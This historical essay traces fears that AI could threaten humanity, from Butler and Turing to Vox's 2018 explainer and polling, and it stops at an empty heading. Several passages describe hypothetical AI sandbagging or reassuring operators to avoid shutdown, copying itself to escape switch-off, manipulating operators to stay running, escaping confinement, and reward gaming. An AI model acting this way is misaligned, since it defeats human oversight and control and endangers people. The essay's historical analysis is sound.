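# The fear that AI could threaten humanity: early warnings, press coverage and public opinion

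## What did Vox report about fear of AI in 2018 and 2019?

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity suspect that machines able to reason for themselves might one day take control from people or destroy them. Writers raised the possibility in the 19th century, before computers existed. Some of the first computer scientists took it seriously, and a small circle of specialists later developed a detailed argument for it. The idea then reached the mainstream press, as two articles on the American news site Vox clearly show.

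Vox staff writer Kelsey Piper wrote two articles about the fear of AI. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, published on 21 December 2018, is a long explainer on why some researchers expected advanced AI to be dangerous. On 9 January 2019, she reported that the American public was already worried about AI catastrophe, citing a new opinion survey by researchers at Oxford.

### Future Perfect

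Both pieces ran in Future Perfect, a section that Vox opened on 15 October 2018. The section was guided by effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out how their money and time can do the most good. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported that the Rockefeller Foundation paid $380,000 over 14 months to start the section. Future Perfect covered subjects from malaria to factory farming, and it included AI because many effective altruists already thought it one of the most important problems in the world.

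In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to effective altruists, Piper compared the Vox section of the same name to a sports desk. She and her colleagues assumed that their readers cared about the most important questions, just as sports reporters assume that theirs care about sports. She said that she, Dylan Matthews, who led the section, and Ezra Klein, who had co-founded Vox, were all effective altruists. She also insisted that Vox kept its editorial independence and that Future Perfect was not a project of the movement. Still, the people who brought the fear to Vox already held it, so the two articles are good evidence that the argument had gained a large platform but weaker evidence that ordinary news reporters had come to believe it.

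Piper had written about the subject once before, in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2 November 2018). She told readers that the risk was more than a "weird worry" of one billionaire, a claim the December explainer then had to support.

### The argument in nine questions

Piper arranged the explainer as nine questions, from what AI is to how worried people should be, and began with failures that anyone can observe. She distinguished narrow AI, which beats people at one defined job such as chess, from general AI, which would surpass them in many fields and which nobody had built. Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, told her that the troubles people already had with narrow AI were a small-scale version of the big worry. These troubles arise without malice, when engineers specify something other than what they want and the system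 pursues what they specified. For example, a program tasked with running up a high score in a video game will alter the score directly if it can. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

The evidence comes from a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind, compiled. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured success by how far the creatures' feet rose above the ground. The creatures instead grew into tall poles and did flips. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear, and exploited it for extra points. In another game, the platforms began to blink and the program gained close to a million points, for reasons its researchers could not explain.

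Piper thinks a machine could become as clever as a person, mainly because of growing computing power. For most of the history of AI, researchers had far less computing power than a human brain has, and methods that had seemed useless began to work once they had more. The cost of computing was still falling about tenfold every ten years. She adds that an AI worse than people at everything except building AI systems could build a better one, which could build a better one still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines would quickly surpass human intelligence. The end point would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field.

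Piper acknowledged the doubters' points that programs needed huge pools of structured data and carefully chosen settings, and that self-driving cars were still mediocre after billions of dollars of investment. She also conceded that nobody knew how to build a system that could read a book and retain its concepts. That concession now looks outdated, since in September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

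The third question is how AI could kill people. Piper imagines a system whose goal is to estimate some number with high confidence. More computers would raise its confidence, and the surest way to get all the world's computers is to kill the people using them with a biological weapon. The example is based on a general claim by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a system will do better at whatever goal it has if it gets more resources and nobody turns it off.

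The explainer is weakest where Piper writes that AI systems "already do that", meaning that they preserve themselves and gather resources, in the form of glitches in games. Her examples do not show this behavior. A program that exploits a scoring bug is doing something its makers did not want, which supports the first step of the argument, but it is not protecting itself from anyone. In 2018, the step from exploiting bugs to catastrophe rested on Omohundro's reasoning.

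If that reasoning holds, an off switch may offer less protection than it seems to. A capable system could predict that worried operators would shut it down, so it would give them reassuring answers or deliberately perform below its ability. If it had internet access, it could copy itself to other computers, and switching off one would then achieve little. Piper suspected that developers would connect their systems to the internet anyway, because connected systems earn more money. With many companies and governments working on AI, everyone's safety would depend on the least cautious of them.

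Piper contrasts this with an estimate that around 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. She asks readers to imagine a world in which almost all climate researchers manage current droughts and wildfires, and about 50 work on a plan to turn things around. She discloses that in 2017 and 2018 she donated to one of the few organisations in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The disclosure is to her credit, but it comes late, because two questions earlier she had already presented MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as one of the people who had reached the alarming conclusion.

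Comparing AI with climate change, Piper grants that scientists understand the climate far better, that warming could put hundreds of millions of lives at risk, and that the policies against it are clearer. But she writes that most AI experts think their field poses a much larger risk of total human extinction. Her reason is that analysts of existential risk consider climate change unlikely to kill everyone. A small group of specialists' judgment about the climate cannot show what most AI experts believe about AI.

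Piper considers whether a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out morality for itself. The researchers she relies on expect it to understand human values perfectly well but keep pursuing the goals it got in training. She therefore concludes that it is time to learn the engineering, and compares building advanced AI to launching a rocket, which people have to get right beforehand.

Sceptics appear throughout the piece. Some thought advanced AI too distant to bother with, and others feared that hype would discredit the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had written that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive but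 not whether it was dangerous. Piper plays down the quarrel. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a prominent doubter, agreed with her that people should work on safety even if an uprising was very unlikely. This agreement about research did not resolve the disagreement about probability.

Her sources were also connected to one another. The explainer quotes Russell, a Berkeley professor, on how badly scientists can misjudge the future. On the day it was published, his centre posted a notice headed "CHAI Influences Vox Article" (CHAI, 2018). Dafoe, who had written with Russell against Etzioni, was one of the two researchers who conducted the survey in the 2019 article.

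### From "all life on earth" to "a good future"

The original explainer opens with the statement that many AI researchers believe advanced systems, "if deployed carelessly, could end all life on earth". A later version of the sentence changes only the outcome, to "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future".

The new wording is much closer to what specialists mean by existential risk, which is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future. If machines took permanent control of the world and kept some people alive, with no prospect of ever governing themselves again, most specialists would call it an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct. The first wording misses that case. It also goes further than necessary, since "all life on earth" includes other species and the explainer is about the danger to people.

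The correction made the danger harder to picture, because it replaced the death of everything with the loss of a good future. In November 2020 the EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings for effective altruists, included the explainer in its unit on AI, so it was the first account of the danger that some newcomers read.

The same ambiguity affects p(doom), the half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Axios explained that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Even without that ambiguity, the estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of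 the field, says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses. A p(doom) is a fair record of how worried someone is, but nobody has a method for checking whether it is right.

### The 2019 article and the survey behind it

The explainer describes a worry among researchers. Piper's 2019 article covers public opinion, using *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, their term for machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since such machines could still perform well below the best human experts.

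More people expected such machines to harm humanity than to benefit it. The Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that ran the survey, reported that 22% thought the technology would be "on balance bad" for humanity and 12% thought it would be "extremely bad", possibly causing human extinction. Another 21% expected it to be on balance good, and 5% extremely good. About a third of the public could therefore be called "worried", and about one person in eight expected a "catastrophe".

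Pollsters cannot question everyone, so they question a sample, which they call representative if it resembles the whole population in age, education and other traits that might affect the answers. One way to get such a sample is to recruit from randomly selected households, each with a known probability of selection, as the research organisation NORC in Chicago does for its panel, according to the American Press Institute. YouGov, the firm that Zhang and Dafoe hired, instead interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to a sample of 2,000 that matched census data on gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI.

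Some groups will still be too small, and weighting corrects for that by counting some answers more than others. If women are half of the population but only 40% of a sample, each woman's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as about 0.83.

The margin of error states how far chance in choosing the sample may have moved a result. AP-NORC (2019), a polling partnership between NORC and the Associated Press, interviewed 1,062 adults in the same month as Piper's article and reported a margin of plus or minus 4.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the poll were repeated many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 4.1 points of the true figure. For a purely random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, which gives 3.0 points for 1,062 people. The published figure is larger mainly because some answers were weighted more than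 others, which increases random variation. By the same formula, a sample of 2,000 has a margin of 2.2 points, or somewhat more after weighting, so chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point lead of harm over benefit in the Oxford survey. The margin covers only sampling error, not whether people understood the question or had thought about it before the interview.

On this point, Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive", and they did not put catastrophe first. When the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that housed their centre, announced the survey, it did not include the balance of harm and benefit among its four key findings. A day after Piper's article, MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* (2019) mentioned the expectation of harm but took its headline from regulation and trust. Vox chose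 to emphasise catastrophe, which was natural for a section that had just covered the subject in nine questions.

Piper herself described a more mixed public when the radio host Kai Ryssdal interviewed her for Marketplace's *Will AI help humanity?*. She distinguished people's doubts about existing AI from their doubts about AI in ten years. As examples of the former, she gave addictive notifications on Twitter and Facebook and an Amazon hiring program that had used gender to identify likely software engineers. She also said that many people in the survey were concerned about losing their jobs. The 34% who expected AI to be bad for humanity may have had any of these concerns in mind, and not all of them were thinking of the danger in her explainer.

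Later that year Piper told her audience of effective altruists that publicity might even do harm. She worried that coverage like her own would persuade millions of people of a simple story about AI when they needed to believe a more complicated one. In the simple story, as she put it, technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In the complicated one, anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, faces technical problems so hard that even strict-looking rules may not prevent a bad result.

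## What did people fear from thinking machines before 1970?

### Butler and Čapek

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English settler who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, and had already published a dialogue about it in *The Press*.

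Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal or plant had changed. Their usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. People were also giving them more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that, over the ages, people would find themselves the inferior race.

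Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to kill them. People would probably live better than in their present "wild state", because machines would need servants to feed them, repair them and help make new ones. Machines would depend on people until they could reproduce by themselves, and Butler noted that people already used machinery to make machinery. He called for "war to the death", with every machine destroyed at once. If that was impossible, he added, human servitude had already begun.

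It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, and his image of "a fertile union between two steam engines" is playful. Proudfoot (2015) argues in *Mocking AI Panic* that the call to stop mechanical progress in *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel, ridicules people who opposed machines. The Press itself later treated his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, as a first version of ideas he developed in the novel. Whether or not he was joking, part of his argument still holds. People who come to depend on machines can lose control to them, even if the machines have no wish to rule.

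*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, starts with Butler's letter and lists it as a warning of existential risk. The extract omits the passage about domestication, so Butler seems closer to predicting extinction than he was. "Existential risk" is still an accurate label, because the term covers permanent subjection as well as extinction.

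Fiction introduced the idea that machines could exterminate humanity. In *R.U.R.* (1921), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers grow more powerful and intelligent and kill every human but one. Muehlhauser also lists *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which machines are ordered to serve people and protect them from harm. They obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The scientists who took up the subject sometimes feared machines that stop obeying, as in Čapek's play, and sometimes machines that obey too thoroughly, as in Williamson's story.

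### "The monster in control"

By the late 1940s, real computers were in the news. In October 1946, newspapers around the world reported a speech by Viscount Mountbatten, the British naval commander, about the coming "electronic brain". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Oxford University Press' blog, collects some of the coverage from the next few years. Journalists warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One article described humanity dying out, "victims of their own brain products". Other journalists worried about work and foresaw a population of "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers". When a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Alan Turing had designed, went on show, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

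Some scientists were uneasy too. Proudfoot quotes William Grey Walter, a pioneer of robotics, who in 1948 found "something sinister" in the new "mechanical monsters". But neither she nor the Oxford post names the newspapers or counts the articles, so it is unclear how common the alarm was. Some coverage was hopeful. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, suggested it might make "sensational discoveries" in engineering and physics, and even solve philosophical problems too hard for people.

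### Was Turing warning or joking?

Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, is often quoted as saying that people should expect machines to take control, but writers often cite the wrong source for this line, his most famous. The 2018 Vox explainer attributes it to his 1950 paper, which makes no such prediction. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes a test, the "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It also answers nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

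Turing came closest to this fear in discussing what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that intellectuals were especially prone to it, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not consider the objection worth refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

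In about 1951, Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He reasoned that machines would not die and could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits", so once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

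Turing raised the subject in another talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the record of the typescript in his archive. If a machine could think, he told listeners, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. He added that the pig or the rat might supersede people in the same way.

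*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), a public lecture by a computer scientist, treats these words as a warning. Proudfoot considers them "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge", and the Oxford post goes further, reading Turing as satirising the whole panic. Wilks and the Oxford post both leave out text that doesn't suit their readings. Wilks joins the sentence about humiliation to one about anxiety, omitting the pig and the rat, which come between them. The Oxford post quotes Turing as calling the danger "remote", but his sentence continues "but not astronomically remote" and ends by calling it "something which can give us anxiety". The post also says he signals his irony by citing *Erewhon* just before the pig and the rat, but he cited it in the other talk.

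Taken as a whole, Turing's passage is both funny and serious. He uses it to explain why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, which supports Proudfoot's reading. But he mentions pigs and rats as a contrast. People have lived beside them for so long, without the animals growing much cleverer, that nobody worries about them, whereas "this new danger is much closer". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He then refuses to offer the usual reassurance that some human quality will always be beyond a machine. He was making a forecast, and the distress it caused amused him. He had no plan for preventing the danger, and the only safeguard he mentions is the power switch.

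### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted people to act. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the possibilities and dangers of the new technology.

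In 1949 an editor at The New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the machine age and rejected his first draft. According to the newsletter Pessimists Archive, the editor later asked him to combine it with a second draft. Wiener declined, and the essay did not run. In the surviving draft, he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do". In another passage, which Vice reprinted decades later, he described any independence given to a learning machine as "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

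Ten years later, on 27 December 1959, Wiener lectured in Chicago to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and in May 1960 its journal, Science, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener begins by attacking the common belief that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it, so people can always step in and change its course. He complained that many had dismissed Butler because of this belief.

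Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, uses them to score every legal move, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of earlier games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, and had escaped "from the completely effective control" of its maker.

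Wiener worried that people might eventually understand every move such a machine made, but too late. A driver whose senses and muscles are too slow will hit the wall, even if he can explain the crash afterwards. Wiener saw the same problem with Turing's safeguard of switching the machine off: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

The machine's speed matters because the order it was given may be wrong. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may make so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener found the same pattern in old stories about magic. In *The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

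His most serious example was "push-button war". A learning machine could not train on real wars of that kind, because fighting enough of them would probably "see humanity already wiped out", so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

Wiener's best-known advice was to check that the goal people give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Researchers much later named this the problem of alignment. Wiener also wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and asked scientists to use their full imagination to examine where new powers might lead. He did not propose a ban, but he called it naive to assume that faster was always better.

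Wiener is less convincing when he compares machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he argues, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", so a clever Greek slave must often have directed his Roman master. As machines improve, Butler's catastrophe therefore "comes nearer and nearer". But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, and Wiener does not explain where a machine would get any. The bottle factory ruins its owner without having any wishes, because it does exactly what he asked.

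### Does Samuel's reply hold up?

The lecture made headlines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a clipping titled "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another, from 1960, in which "IBM Experts" said electronic brains were no threat to "Man's World". The most substantial response came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program.

Arthur L. Samuel's reply appeared in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has gone into it comes out. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. In Samuel's view, anyone who thought otherwise believed either in magic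 or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't address the bottle factory. The owner intends maximum output, and making ever more bottles is a subsidiary intention derived from that one. The owner would therefore be ruined even if the machine works as Samuel describes.

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" also confuses two claims. A program's output does follow from its instructions and data, but that does not mean the people who wrote the instructions know what the output will be. Turing had already made this distinction in his broadcast of May 1951. He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but pointed out that people can give orders without knowing what will follow from them.

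Samuel's own program consistently beat him, which was awkward for his argument. He attributed its wins to perfect memory, accuracy and speed, not to any knowledge that a person could not have. That may well be true, but Wiener's complaint was precisely about speed.

Samuel had the stronger argument about the machines of his own day. Each did one narrow job by following detailed instructions written by people, and there was no sign of a revolt. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Much later, in comments on Wiener's writings, including *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still regretted Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". IBM sold computers and had good reason to want calm customers, but about half of Samuel's argument holds up on its merits.

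### Fortune asks whether the computer will outwit man

The business press was more sympathetic to Samuel's side. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in Fortune, opens with Frankenstein's monster and the ancient fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers. Burck then examines three other fears: mass unemployment, a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role" for most people, and the temptation to leave important decisions, including moral ones, to a machine because its answers look so neat.

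He dismisses the first and relies on Samuel for the second. Samuel thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than the machine ends up with, so people would always remain superior to machines. He fully expected programs that could design and build more powerful machines, but only after someone had shown them how. The only possible exception he saw was an artificial brain that acted independently of people, and he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

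Burck supports this with an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The estimate made the fear look absurd, but it was wrong by his own figures. He counts 10 billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion. If every neuron had 10,000 connections, the highest number he mentions, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed sum.

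Some of Burck's experts were less calm. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted an era that would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines", and thought computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology stood by his forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. (A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.) Burck called such men "optimistic extremists". They saw machines that outdid people as an achievement to look forward to.

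The warnings in the article concern the third fear. David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler had written in Science that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. The psychologist Ulric Neisser raised a concern similar to Wiener's about the literal-minded genie. He observed that a computer pursues only its assigned problem, while a person always has many motives at once. He thought this harmless in technical work but dangerous in government or war.

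Burck found the warnings one-sided but conceded that "only fools will not be given pause by them". He trusted competition to keep business sensible, because a company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. But once the machine's judgment is better than the manager's, competition punishes the company that refuses to hand over. By 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, was making this argument about countries. A state that gave a superhuman machine all the information it needed would in effect surrender to it, and a state that held back would be dominated by one that had not. Cade concluded that someone would build the machine sooner or later.

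Fortune's archive newsletter later made Burck's article sound more alarmed than it was. *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024) presents the sentence about smarter rivals as a warning to business, but Burck had written it to reassure his readers.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, opposed Samuel's rule that the maker must understand more than the machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, which is essentially what later writers call a superintelligence.

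Good reasoned from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would in turn design even better ones. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

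The first part follows from the definition, but "unquestionably" does not. Better machines may be harder to design, so even a cleverer designer may need longer than its predecessor did. The total time depends heavily on how the design time changes from one machine to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. Ten generations take just under four years, and the endless series takes exactly four. In general, if the first step takes *T* years and each later step takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the total is *T*/(1 − *r*) years. If each step is only a tenth shorter than the last, the same two-year start gives a total of 20 years.

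If each step instead takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the first four take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, or just over 16 years in total. The machines keep improving, but more and more slowly, so there is no explosion. Even steps that get shorter don't always lead to an explosion. If they take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

The size of the improvements matters as much as their timing. If the first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines will never be more than about a fifth better than the first one, however many generations follow. Good's argument makes an intelligence explosion conceivable, but whether one would happen depends on how hard machine design becomes as machines improve, and in 1965 nobody had measurements that could settle that.

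Similar ideas had appeared years earlier. In 1949 lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Machines below that level can only build simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive". A year later Turing compared a mind to a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" for ideas.

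Minsky raised a version of this fear in Scientific American in September 1966. In a passage reprinted in the magazine's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he explains that the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin. He left open whether people could keep control of the machines, or would even want to.

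Good was more hopeful. He thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is circular, because people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, but could trust its advice only if it were already docile. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point about control. Flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* also quotes his remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

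Good had put the alternatives more starkly in 1959. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, he wrote that an explosion of machine design would lead either to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he had also considered how Turing's idea of switching off the power might fail. A machine motivated to stay on could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good wrote that people should therefore watch a machine's motivation, as they should a politician's. He wanted an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

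Good's 1965 paper nevertheless begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In an extract that Gizmodo published from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat objects that people who quote the famous passage almost always leave out this sentence and the condition about docility. Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good described the opening sentence as a product of the Cold War and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

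## How did the fear become a worked-out argument between 1970 and 2014?

By 1970 the main ideas behind the fear were in print. Wiener had described a machine that carries out the wrong order too well, and Good had described machines that design better machines. But nobody had joined them into one argument that a critic could check step by step. A few writers did so over the next four decades, most of them outside mainstream AI research.

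These writers disagreed about whether the outcome would be bad. Some expected annihilation, while others expected a transformation of human life so complete that it might end death. Still others expected machines to succeed humans as worthy heirs. Several moved between these views, sometimes within a single essay.

### Weizenbaum's limits and Moravec's heirs

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. He thought that judging a defendant or treating a troubled patient takes an understanding that comes only from living a human life.

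Weizenbaum's worry applies even without superintelligence, and even if machines obey perfectly. That may be why later theorists made little use of his work. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) cites Weizenbaum's book only for ELIZA, as an example of how readily people attribute minds to simple programs.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, favored letting machines take humanity's place. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, he admits that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asks why anyone should rush to build them. He answers that "we have very little choice", because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will destroy a culture that stands still, while one that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever". Moravec wanted the culture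 to survive, and he thought machines could carry it on without people.

His later book *Robot* gives a grimmer picture of the handover. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprints a passage in which Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America. Mammals from the north displaced almost all of them within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. In a completely free market, as Moravec describes it, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and, without any malice, outbid people until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax those industries and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

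Whether such machines would be worthy heirs depends partly on whether they would be conscious, as Good noticed in 1970. If machines replaced people and felt nothing, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting, but no one would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, which he still ranked above human societies where most people had lived in misery. The idea of welcoming machine successors persisted after Moravec's books. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training software by reward, who in 2015 imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would really be so bad if humans were not the last intelligent beings.

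### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, discussed annihilation, salvation and succession in one essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He told a symposium sponsored by NASA that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event "the Singularity" because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working there. Because people complained that AI enthusiasts were always thirty years from success, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

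Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed. The machines of 1992 might then be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress could level off before anything "woke up".

Vinge did not think people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually devise "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He expected strict rules built into the machine to fail because they would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favor the rival. He thought legal bans would also fail, since they would only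 ensure that someone else got the technology first.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but not the most frightening outcome. Minds roughly equal to a person's might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. In the best case, humans would become their own successors and live as long as they liked, but he found even this unsettling. A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would end up with little in common with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

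The inventor Ray Kurzweil had no such doubts. He predicted 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century and dated the singularity to 2045, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). The astronomer Martin Rees, who worried about other threats to humanity, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

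### Joy asks scientists to stop

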